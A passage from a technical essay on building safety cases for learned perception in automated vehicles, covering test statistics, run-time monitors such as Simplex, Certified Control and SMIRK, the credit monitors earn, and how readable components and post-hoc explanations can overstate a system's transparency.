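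The method also depends on correct records of the conditions. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-weather results as fog, the estimate for fog rose quickly because there were few real fog results to offset the errors. For the rarest conditions, there is almost no data. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method puts the chance of detecting such a truck at 33%, but two thirds of the belief is unassigned, and most of the 33% comes from the starting assumption of 50%.

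### The BSI worked example

Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for BSI combines these pieces in one safety argument for a camera system that detects stop signs. The vehicle's safety analysis leads to three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the vehicle's path, correctly report no sign in more than 99% of the frames without one, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

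Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with one that engineers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. He points out that the team has to justify this replacement. That will be difficult, because a detector can miss more signs and still reach 0.90 if it makes fewer false detections. The team would do better to use the combined score to choose between candidate networks and to test the three requirements separately.

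The requirements also need to account for errors over time. A detector that finds 19 out of 20 stop signs in every frame where they appear, but misses the other sign in every frame, meets the 95% requirement, although the vehicle would drive past one stop sign in 20. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections allows up to 360 frames with false detections an hour.

The data requirements are the most useful part of the example. They cover relevance (images like those from the vehicle's own camera, showing signs found in the UK), accuracy (boxes that enclose the whole sign), balance (equal numbers of each sign) and completeness (every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs). The team checked the data against each requirement and recorded what it did about the gaps. The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, so the team removed signs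 that don't exist in the UK. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team generated some that did.

Completeness is harder to achieve than the example suggests. The listed levels of the six features give 1,728 combinations. Under the zero-failure bound, supporting the 95% requirement in each combination takes at least 59 independent signs, or about 102,000 stop signs in total. That is roughly twice the size of the whole image set, which covers 43 kinds of sign. Some combinations never occur, but the rest still need far more signs than most teams will collect. A team therefore has to decide which combinations to test separately. The analysis of triggering conditions is the best guide because it identifies those where a miss leads to a crash.

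Synthetic images don't close the gap, because ten versions of one photograph with different amounts of rain are not ten independent trials, and artificial rain that looks right to a person may not affect the network the way real rain does. In the example, separate staff prepare the verification data, and the DeepCert tool finds where performance drops below the requirement. The chosen network's performance stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. That level is an image-processing setting, so the developer still has to work out the equivalent visibility in metres before using it to restrict where the vehicle drives.

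### What the error probability leaves out

An error probability of 5% covers only chance in the selection of trials, not mistakes in the test itself. Suppose the people labelling the recordings leave out one car in 1,000, and the detector misses exactly those cars. A test with 30,000 trials would then show no failures and appear to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the true failure rate is ten times that limit.

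Safety engineers call the doubt that remains about a claim, after all the evidence is in, assurance uncertainty. No formula adds it up, but a developer can make it visible by arguing separately that the test deserves trust. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, break this argument into four claims. For G7, they would be:

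- **The test can reveal the faults that matter.** The recordings include the dark, wet and partly hidden cars that the detector might miss.
- **The sample is representative.** The recordings match the roads, weather and traffic of the operational design domain.
- **The measurement is relevant.** The quantity that testers measure tracks the one in the contract. Runs of missed frames do, but an average score may not.
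- **The result extends to the rest of the inputs.** It still holds for conditions that nobody has identified.

Burton and colleagues find ordinary test sets weak on all four. For example, test data tends to have the same gaps as training data because the same team usually collects both. They also assess a method that proves a network's output stays the same under every small change to an image within a set range. The proof is sound for the images the engineers choose, but it is unclear how the result relates to performance on the road. They conclude that the existing methods provide "evidence of only limited value" and recommend combining several of them.

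An assessor can turn each of the four claims into a question with a checkable answer. If the developer has no evidence for the second claim, for instance, the assessor can ask for a comparison of the test recordings with a month of ordinary driving.

### Explanations of the network as evidence

Burton and colleagues also looked inside a network to see whether a test set was good enough. They required a camera system to detect pedestrians who are partly hidden, for example behind a baby stroller. They trained a small network and looked for internal channels that respond to the lower half of the body. Then they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich and measured the responses again.

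In the ten channels the researchers list, the response to the lower body appeared in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible and in 5% to 25% when it was covered. The network had evidently learned to use legs as a cue. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this, because it does not show why they were missed. The researchers therefore treated the result as counter-evidence. It gave them reason to doubt that their test set contained enough pedestrians with hidden legs to expose the weakness, though it did not directly weaken the claim about the network.

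This is an undercutting defeater. The experiment leaves open whether the network misses people whose legs are hidden, since other channels may respond to heads and shoulders, so the team still has to test for that.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) gives explanations more weight. It applies saliency maps, a form of heat map, to X-ray images of welds. In one image, the network correctly reported a defect, and the map highlighted the dark line where weld metal was missing. The paper treats this match as evidence that the network decides in a valid way, and says a mismatch would call for a risk assessment.

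A map that highlights the edge of the film instead of the weld is a good reason to investigate. A map that highlights the weld is a much weaker reason to trust the network, because even 100 such maps don't limit how often it overlooks defects in other images. People also tend to find a sensible-looking map convincing, so it can raise their confidence in a detector without providing any new information about its error rate.

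In the stopped-car example, the dangerous error is a missing bounding box. Testers usually make a heat map for a box that the detector has produced, so here they have nothing to explain unless they already know that a car was there.

Suppose heat maps show that the LiDAR detector relies heavily on reflections from number plates. The developer should record this as a defeater against G7 and test the detector on cars with dirty, missing or hidden plates. If the detector meets its contract in enough of those encounters, the defeater is resolved. If the heat maps look sensible, the estimate of p does not change.

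## Adding run-time checks and crediting them

Tests can show how often the detector breaks its contract, but they don't protect the vehicle when it does. Developers therefore often add a run-time monitor, which checks proposed actions or perception outputs during operation and can override them. A monitor can stop some breaches from causing a crash, but only if it still works when the detector has failed.

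### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture runs a complex controller, which performs well and may contain a neural network, alongside a simple, conservative one that engineers have verified. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the designer defines a safe region, which excludes states such as collisions. This region contains a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller controls the system until it reaches the edge of the recovery region, and then the simple one takes over. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

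*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) gives a small working example. A neural network with 128 hidden neurons controls a system whose state x consists of four numbers. A monitor calculates xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix of weights, to get a single number that grows as the system becomes less stable. After a push, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the system back to a safe state, and then the network resumed control. People can trust this arrangement without understanding the network, provided x is correct.

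On the road, x comes from perception, so Simplex has the same weakness as RSS. If the detector misses a stopped car, a backup braking rule never takes over. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, Simplex removes the complex controller from the trusted base (the parts of a system on which its safety depends) but leaves perception in it.

### Why a second, simpler perception system is not enough

An obvious remedy is to give the monitor a simple perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because they want a monitor to have three properties:

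- **Verifiable:** It is simple enough for engineers to verify formally or test exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** It intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
- **Sensitive:** It prevents accidents in a wide range of typical conditions, instead of merely making them less severe.

A monitor that never lets the vehicle move is verifiable and sensitive but not tolerant. Ordinary automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, so it is unlikely to be verifiable.

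Snow shows why the properties conflict. Suppose a monitor brakes whenever at least 10% of the laser points come from something nearby. It will miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5% of them. With a lower threshold it would detect the motorcycle, but it would also brake for snowflakes. To tell the two apart, it needs a snow filter, which makes it harder to verify. A monitor that uses camera images would probably need a neural network.

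This is an unproven judgement about current perception methods, and it matters less for some hazards than for others. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the counter-argument that a last-second monitor can do little except brake or swerve, so it may not need much information about the situation. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A conventional backup is therefore much more promising for avoiding a stopped car than for protecting the vehicle as a whole.

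Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, which differ mainly in where the monitor (which they call a guard) gets its description of the surroundings:

| Arrangement | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| A rule-based guard uses the planner's perception | Engineers can verify the guard but not assure it |
| The guard has separate learned perception | Also not assurable, unless something compares the two descriptions |
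| Two learned perception systems build one shared description | Weakly assurable |
| A conventional backup uses no machine learning | Assurable, but its interventions may be crude |
| A rule-based guard and a conventional backup | Assurable, with fewer crude interventions |

The last arrangement resembles the protection of nuclear power plants, where a limitation system acts before the assured shutdown system has to. The rule-based guard makes emergency braking rarer, while the safety argument relies on the backup.

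The layers also have to suit each other. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. The main system therefore has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the backup, even if this makes its driving less efficient.

### Certified Control

Jackson and colleagues' own solution, Certified Control, leaves perception to the main system and has the monitor check the evidence. This is useful because it is often much easier to check an answer than to find one. The main system must submit a certificate with each action it proposes, containing:

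1. the action, such as continuing at the current speed;
2. sensor readings that support it, which the sensor has signed cryptographically so that the main system cannot alter or invent them;
3. if necessary, an interpretation of the readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one. The main system may use any neural network to select the readings, since the monitor should reject a selection that does not support the action. The detector is no longer in the trusted base, which still includes the sensors, the brakes and their low-level control.

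The researchers built such a monitor for driving in snow. The main controller treats isolated laser points as snowflakes, removes them and submits the rest to the monitor. The monitor checks that these points are all at least one stopping distance away, extend across the full width and height of the lane, and have small enough gaps between them.

These checks work because a laser beam reached each point without hitting anything on the way. If the points in a row are at most 20 centimetres apart, for example, an object wider than that must block at least one beam. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its points, it leaves a gap that the monitor can find.

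In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted certificates while paper confetti fell in front of the scanner. The researchers then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. Of the controller's lines, 2,064 belong to two software libraries and only 98 generate the certificate, which makes the ratio less impressive. But this controller used no machine learning, and a neural detector would widen the gap.

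The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code follows its specification, and they used the solver Z3 to check the reasoning about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points. The specification still doesn't fully support their claim about height. They say the certificate rules out obstacles taller than the permitted spacing between rows plus the permitted deviation of a point from its row. But points in one row may deviate upward while those in the row below deviate downward, so the limit must include the deviation twice. The Z3 check could not detect this because it covered only gaps along a single line. The mistake is easy to correct, and a reader can find it because the specification is so short.

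Jackson and colleagues list several other limits:

- The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size.
- A tall but very thin object, or a slanting one, can fit between the points.
- They did not implement the signatures. In timing tests, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest method.
- The monitor judges each certificate separately, without using earlier ones.
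- A bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate and stop the vehicle when the road is clear.

A full-size vehicle would have a further problem on an open road, where some beams would hit nothing within range, return no point and leave a gap in the certificate. If engineers set the monitor to ignore such gaps, it could also ignore the gap left by a wet, dark car that reflects almost no light. They would need another way to tell the two kinds of gap apart before using this certificate for the stopped car.

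They also designed certificates for lane markings in camera images. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, correctly spaced and visible in the image. They had not verified the code for these checks.

### SMIRK: a published safety case with an out-of-distribution check

An out-of-distribution check estimates whether an input resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the system stops relying on the detector's output. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the safety case, code and data for a learned component that includes such a check. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that helps avoid hitting pedestrians, and it runs in a driving simulator. It assists a human driver, who remains responsible for the car.

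It works in five steps:

1. Radar detects an object, and conventional code calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the person. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one.
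4. A set of hand-written rules checks whether the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the system is confident enough after these checks, it brakes at maximum force.

The out-of-distribution check can therefore prevent braking but never start it. The operational design domain is deliberately restricted to a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

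Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences | 99.87% | 97.7% |

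The check brought false positives within the limit but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but in their results for the last one they allow 3% of sequences to fail, whereas the requirement allows only 1%. Under the 1% limit, the detector meets that requirement without the check but not with it.

In the separate results for men, women and children, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses (92%) involved the only adult man in this test set, a construction worker. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The check evidently rejected the worker as unfamiliar in those images. SMIRK doesn't brake for a rejected object, and it ignores that object in every later frame. The miss rate per image therefore doesn't show how many encounters SMIRK would fail to brake in.

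This design is defensible for driver assistance. Borg and colleagues reason that the driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract unnecessary emergency braking. A driverless vehicle has nobody to correct a miss, so an unfamiliar object in its path should make it slow down.

The team also ran the whole system in simulated scenarios. It never braked for the geometric shapes used as false targets. In all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios, it started braking as soon as the radar logic reported a time to collision under four seconds, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one collision, the car had slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s when it hit them. Hard braking over most of that distance would have reduced the speed much more. The test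 measured the braking delay only from the first radar warning, so an assessor should ask whether that warning came too late.

Borg and colleagues report several gaps in their evidence. The simulated world contains only what their scripts put there, so it gave the network few examples of anything other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The out-of-distribution check was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. The detector found 84% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, or 78% with the check. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

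### How much credit a monitor earns

A monitor's value depends on c, the share of the main perception's dangerous errors that it catches in time. If the detector breaks its contract p times per hour, (1 − c)p breaches per hour get past the monitor. This rate falls by half if the monitor catches half the breaches, and tenfold if it catches 90%. In the stopped-car argument, the condition p + q ≤ L becomes (1 − c)p + q ≤ L, and the developer has to add a goal for c with its own evidence.

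Counting harmless errors can easily inflate the estimate of c. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are harmless, such as missing a distant car. A monitor that catches 850 of the harmless errors and 50 of the 100 dangerous ones catches 90% of all errors but only halves the risk.

Testing the monitor on ordinary cars is also misleading. A backup sensor that misses 1% of all cars may miss half of those that the detector misses, because the same rain or glare can affect both. Only dangerous failures of the detector count as trials. By the zero-failure bound, to support a claim that c is at least 90% with a 5% error probability, the monitor must catch all of 29 independent failures. For 99%, it must catch all of 299. A good detector produces few such failures, so developers may have to create artificial ones and show that they resemble real ones.

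The monitor also has to catch the error early enough, and the vehicle has to respond safely. In a monitor template, Bloomfield and colleagues address recovery actions separately from the guards that trigger them. If the monitor detects every missed car but half the warnings come too late for the vehicle to stop, c is at most 50%.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring three things: the safety gain from the monitor, the residual hazard, and the availability cost, which is the performance lost by using it. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how researchers measure a monitor's benefits and drawbacks in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without it, then counting the failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. *Explaining Unreliable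 Perception in Automated Driving* applies the three measures to a monitor made of fuzzy rules. A readable monitor needs this testing as much as an opaque one, because reading a rule doesn't show how many of the detector's failures it will catch.

Run-time monitors can miss many errors and still make a system much less available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors for a camera system that helps aircraft land. Without monitors, the detector made errors on about 20% of the images. A combination of three kinds of monitor, including an out-of-distribution check, rejected about half the errors but reduced availability by about 0.3. Even if all the errors were equally dangerous, a safety case could credit the monitors with only halving the risk.

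False alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose perception failures would cause ten severe crashes in 10,000 hours, and a monitor prevents nine of them. If one unnecessary braking event in 100 causes a severe crash, the outcome depends on how often the monitor brakes without reason:

| Unnecessary braking | Crashes the monitor fails to prevent | Crashes from false alarms | Total in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
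| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Once per 100 hours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Once per 10 hours | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With one false alarm per 100 hours, the improvement is fivefold instead of tenfold. With one per 10 hours, the vehicle is less safe than without the monitor. G1 doesn't cover crashes caused by unnecessary braking, so the developer needs a separate limit on those crashes before taking credit for the monitor.

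### Vehicles in which rules check a learned planner

Two companies have recently described vehicle designs that check the output of a learned planner. The designs differ in how much perception the planner and the check share.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system in the company's driverless cars. One learned component combines camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and other features, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "World Decoder", which proposes trajectories and produces signals for validating them. A separate layer on the vehicle then verifies the trajectories.

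Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and says it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Those limits and laws may be readable, but the post describes the layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system", so the check isn't purely rule-based.

Neither post describes separate perception for the validation layer, and the 2025 account indicates that the layer's signals come from the same learned components as the trajectories. A safety case could give the layer substantial credit for catching bad plans, but for a stopped car that the learned components miss, it should assume that c is zero until tests show otherwise.

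NVIDIA supplies chips and software for automated vehicles. Its product brief for the Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a design with less sharing, in which an end-to-end model plans directly from sensor data alongside a modular system with its own perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails lead to either a validated version of the model's plan or a fallback plan. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and included perception and emergency braking in the same layer.

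The brief's diagram has a single source of sensor data, so the two paths appear to share sensors but not the processing that follows. The modular system may therefore detect a car that the end-to-end model overlooks. But the modular system's perception may also be learned, in which case Bloomfield and Rushby would not consider the check assurable, however readable its rules are. To claim credit for the check, a developer would have to collect encounters in which the end-to-end model failed to respond to a stopped car and count how often the modular system detected the car in time to brake.

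## Reviewing the case for transparency-washing

Rules are much easier to describe than a neural network, so a developer explaining a vehicle that uses both will naturally say more about the rules. Reviewers then have to check whether the safety case treats evidence about the rules as evidence that the whole vehicle is safe.

### The term and its four forms

The legal scholar Zalnieriute (2021) introduced the term in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* after examining initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. Zalnieriute argues that a company's focus on transparency draws attention away from larger questions about its power and conduct, and towards minor procedural matters that are unlikely to change anything. Zalnieriute later extended the criticism to governments in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*.

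For a safety case, transparency-washing should be defined more narrowly, as presenting a system as more open to inspection than it is, so that it gains unjustified trust or credit. This can happen even when every statement is true. Suppose the developer of the vehicle in the stopped-car example publishes every line of the braking rule, along with the proof. A reader may then believe that someone has also checked how the vehicle detects cars.

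Transparency-washing can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer may write "interpretable controller" in a report, and a manager may change it to "interpretable driving system" for a presentation. The reviewer has to correct the claim whatever the motive.

In a hybrid system, transparency-washing takes four main forms:

| Form | Sign in a safety case |
|---|---|
| Crediting the controller's readability to the whole system | The top claim includes "interpretable" or "verified", but the evidence for that word concerns only the rules |
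| Putting a small readable controller behind a large opaque encoder (a network that turns raw sensor data into a few numbers) | The case gives the controller's size but no names or units for its inputs |
| Relying on named variables that carry more information than their names suggest | Someone trained the controller on perception's outputs, and the only evidence for the names is an accuracy score |
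| Offering an after-the-fact explanation as the cause of a decision | A plot, heat map or written reason supports a claim about how the system decides, but nobody changed the supposed cause to see what happened |

### Crediting the whole system

Research papers often describe hybrid models as having the strengths of both parts. Quesada, del Jesus and González (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, review dozens of these models and present them as a way to combine the accuracy of black boxes with the transparency of interpretable models. In one design they describe, each input goes first to an interpretable model, and a black box takes over if that model cannot answer. One way to train the pair is to give the easiest examples to the interpretable model and the rest to the black box.

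Suppose a partly interpretable system processes 10,000 inputs. Readable rules handle 9,000 easy ones with an error rate of 0.1%, and a black box handles 1,000 hard ones with an error rate of 5%. The developer could truthfully say that readable rules make 90% of the system's decisions, but the rules make only 9 errors while the black box makes 50, or about 85% of the total. A safety case that gives the share of decisions made by readable rules should also give the share of dangerous errors made by the black box.

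In the stopped-car pipeline, the two parts run one after the other, so every decision uses the readable rule. The developer could truthfully claim that 100% of braking decisions follow readable rules, but that figure would not show how often the detector misses a car.

Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the results. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely. Participants who could see how a model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because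 they had too much information to process.

The participants were lay people making quick estimates, so the result does not count against an engineer's proof of the braking rule. It is more relevant to a safety case that assumes a human supervisor will catch errors because a screen shows the system's reasoning. That assumption needs its own test, with real supervisors and deliberately inserted errors.

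### What two developers claim and disclose

Waymo and NVIDIA, whose designs the previous section described, both make public claims about checking a learned planner. Their claims say less about perception than a quick reader might assume:

| Claim | What the developer discloses | What a safety case would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (2025 and 2026): "demonstrably safe" AI, with an independent layer that checks every proposed path | The layer is itself based on AI, and its signals appear to come from the same learned components as the paths | The share of missed objects that the layer catches |
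| NVIDIA (2026): safety guardrails made of "deterministic, rule-based functions" | The same layer includes perception, and the design appears to have one shared source of sensor data | Whether that perception is learned, and how often both paths miss the same car |

Neither company claims that people can read the whole system, and Waymo says openly that its checking layer uses AI. A developer can also demonstrate safety from a driving record without making anything readable. So these are not clear cases of transparency-washing. The risk arises when someone copies words such as "independent" and "deterministic" into a safety case. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, so if a car is missing from the input, the function will ignore the car every time.

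### Nineteen neurons behind a camera network

A research project from 2020 is a good example of the second form. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, built a network that keeps a car in its lane using only 19 control neurons. The design draws on the nervous system of a threadworm, and it works in two stages:

1. A convolutional network, a common type of network for images, reduces each camera image to 32 numbers.
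2. The 19 neurons turn those numbers into a steering command through 253 connections.

The researchers trained both parts together on many hours of human driving around Boston. *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved, said the system need not count as a black box and "can be understood by humans".

That fairly describes the 19 neurons. The researchers could record each one while the car drove, and they said they could identify its role in any driving decision. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) gives an example of such an analysis, plotting the response of one neuron in a controller of this kind against the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane. The neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the centre. Engineers would find it much harder to analyse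 a network with thousands of neurons this way.

But the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Even if each of the 253 connections had ten parameters, the control part would hold only about 3% of the total. Nearly all the rest are in the convolutional network, which, according to IST Austria, selects the important parts of the image. The 19 neurons cannot react to anything it leaves out.

The 32 numbers also have no names or units, which matters more for a safety case than the size of the encoder. In the stopped-car pipeline, a tester can compare a reported distance with a measured one, but the learned features have no true values to check against. The developer therefore cannot write a perception contract, prove the controller safe under it, or separate the risk of perception failures from that of control failures. The developer can only test the encoder and controller together as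 one black box.

The researchers also found that the network focused on the roadside and the horizon in the images. This is encouraging, but it does not put an upper limit on how often the car will leave its lane. When they tested the real car on a private track with narrower roads and no lane markings, no model trained on public roads drove well, and they had to train new ones on recordings from the track. An audit of the 19 neurons would have been a poor predictor of this, because the difference was in the images.

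The paper's abstract makes a more cautious claim than the press release, offering the design for "task-specific parts of a complex autonomous system". A safety case could cite the 19 neurons as a way to help investigators understand an unexpected steering command, but it should not describe the lane keeping as auditable from camera to steering wheel.

### Variables that carry more than their names

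Concept bottleneck models seem to solve the problem of unnamed features. In a bird classifier, for example, one network scores each photograph on concepts people chose, such as "has black wings", and a second model names the species using only those scores. Anyone who reads the scores therefore appears to know the basis for the decision.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used a small example to show why this can be wrong:

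1. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits.
2. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was now always no.
3. They trained a second network to decide, from those two scores alone, whether each digit was odd or even.

The correct answers are the same for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

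This happened because the scores are graded rather than yes-or-no. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so a 9 may score higher than a 0 although neither is a 4. The scores therefore carry information about the digit's shape, and the second network learned to use it. Researchers call this leakage. An accuracy of 69% means that the two scores together hold at least 0.11 bits about whether the digit is odd, out of a possible 1 bit, while the correct yes-or-no answers hold none.

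Leakage occurred even though the first network had finished training before the second one started, so training the two stages separately does not prevent it. The second stage only has to learn from the first stage's outputs for leakage to occur.

Something similar could happen in a vehicle if the developer trains a planner on a perception network's scores for "stopped car in lane". If the score is usually 0.97 on wet roads and 0.91 on dry ones, the planner may learn to brake earlier at 0.97. A reviewer would probably think it brakes earlier because the detection is more certain. If an update then changes the scores on wet roads, the planner may stop braking earlier in the rain, even if the network detects stopped cars as reliably as before.

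The braking rule in the stopped-car example largely avoids this problem because engineers derived it from physics and it uses the distance only as a distance. The rule could acquire the problem if someone tuned its margins to one particular detector's outputs.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much extra information about the outcome y each concept carries:

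Leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true value of the concept and ĉᵢ is the network's score for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result is zero if the score contains no more information about the outcome than the true concept does.

They also compared pairs of models that look almost identical on the usual measures. In this table, the first figure in each cell belongs to the model with less leakage:

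| Test data | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on the final task | Loss of accuracy with true concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.990 and 0.991 | 0 and 0.301 |
| Simple 2D shapes | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.965 and 0.965 | 0 and 0.139 |
| Simple 3D shapes | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0 and 0.674 |

The last column shows how much worse the second stage does on the true concept values than a second stage trained on them. Both models for 3D shapes are always right when the second stage uses the model's own concept scores. When it gets the true values instead, one model is still always right, but the other is right only about a third of the time. That model was using its scores in a way that didn't match their concept labels, which an accuracy test could not reveal.

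Developers of driving systems can run the same test in a simulator by giving the controller the true positions and speeds instead of the perception system's estimates. If the driving gets worse, the controller depends on something other than the named quantities. Parisini and colleagues warn that the test can miss leakage, so a good result does not rule it out.

Their work on the causes of leakage shows a risk in making the readable part as simple as possible. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the named concepts lacked information the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was a linear formula but the task was not linear. In both cases, training had pushed the missing information or calculation into the opaque stage. A very short controller that drives surprisingly well therefore needs a closer look.

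Some newer models represent each concept by a list of numbers rather than a single score. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts from one such model, which identifies birds. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the concepts' names could not have explained much about its decisions.

Other papers reach similar conclusions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It adds that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage prevents people from reading a concept's score as the probability that the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) rejects, in its title, the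 idea that such models force decisions through their concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no values solve the problem of leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to graded scores, and Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that pass on only yes-or-no values and train the second stage on true values. But Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the input. Yes-or-no values therefore reduce leakage, but a controller with many of them still needs the test with true values.

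Leakage can affect what happens when a doctor corrects an AI system. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. Correcting the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

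### Explanations after the fact

An explanation produced separately from the decision can be wrong even when it looks convincing. Huang and Hooker, in an article for the Wharton business school, describe research with Xi Xin on partial dependence plots, which insurers use to show how a model's predictions vary with one factor, such as a driver's age. To find the value for "young", the procedure sets every customer's recorded age to "young" and averages the model's predictions.

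Some of the resulting records describe combinations of traits that rarely occur, such as a young driver with decades of experience. The researchers changed a model's predictions for these combinations until the plot looked neutral, while predictions for real customers stayed largely the same.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose half the customers are young with little experience and the other half are old with a lot of it:

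| Customer | Original price | Altered price |
|---|---|---|
| Young, little experience (real) | 200 | 200 |
| Old, much experience (real) | 100 | 100 |
| Young, much experience (invented by the plot) | 200 | 100 |
| Old, little experience (invented by the plot) | 100 | 200 |

The original model's plot shows 200 for young drivers and 100 for old ones. The altered model's plot shows (200 + 100)/2 = 150 for both, so age seems to make no difference, even though every real customer pays the same as before.

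According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI*, the researchers demonstrated this on data about car insurance claims and criminal offenders. They advise against using such plots to show that a model does not discriminate, particularly when the people who produce the plots and those who rely on them have opposing interests.

They altered the model on purpose, but Huang and Hooker caution that such tools can also mislead when no one intends it. For example, an engineer might plot a LiDAR detector's confidence against distance by changing the distance in each record but not the number of laser points. Distant cars return few points, so the plot would include unrealistic cars at 80 metres with as many points as cars at 10 metres. It could show steady confidence at every distance even if the detector misses most real cars at 80 metres.

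Written explanations raise a similar problem. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the driving model Alpamayo R1, its planned path often changed little even when its written reason changed. Some of the changes to the reason may have been mere rewording, but the result gives no assurance that the reason determines the path. A developer could test this by editing the reason, for instance replacing "the car ahead has stopped" with "the road is clear", and checking whether the path changes accordingly.

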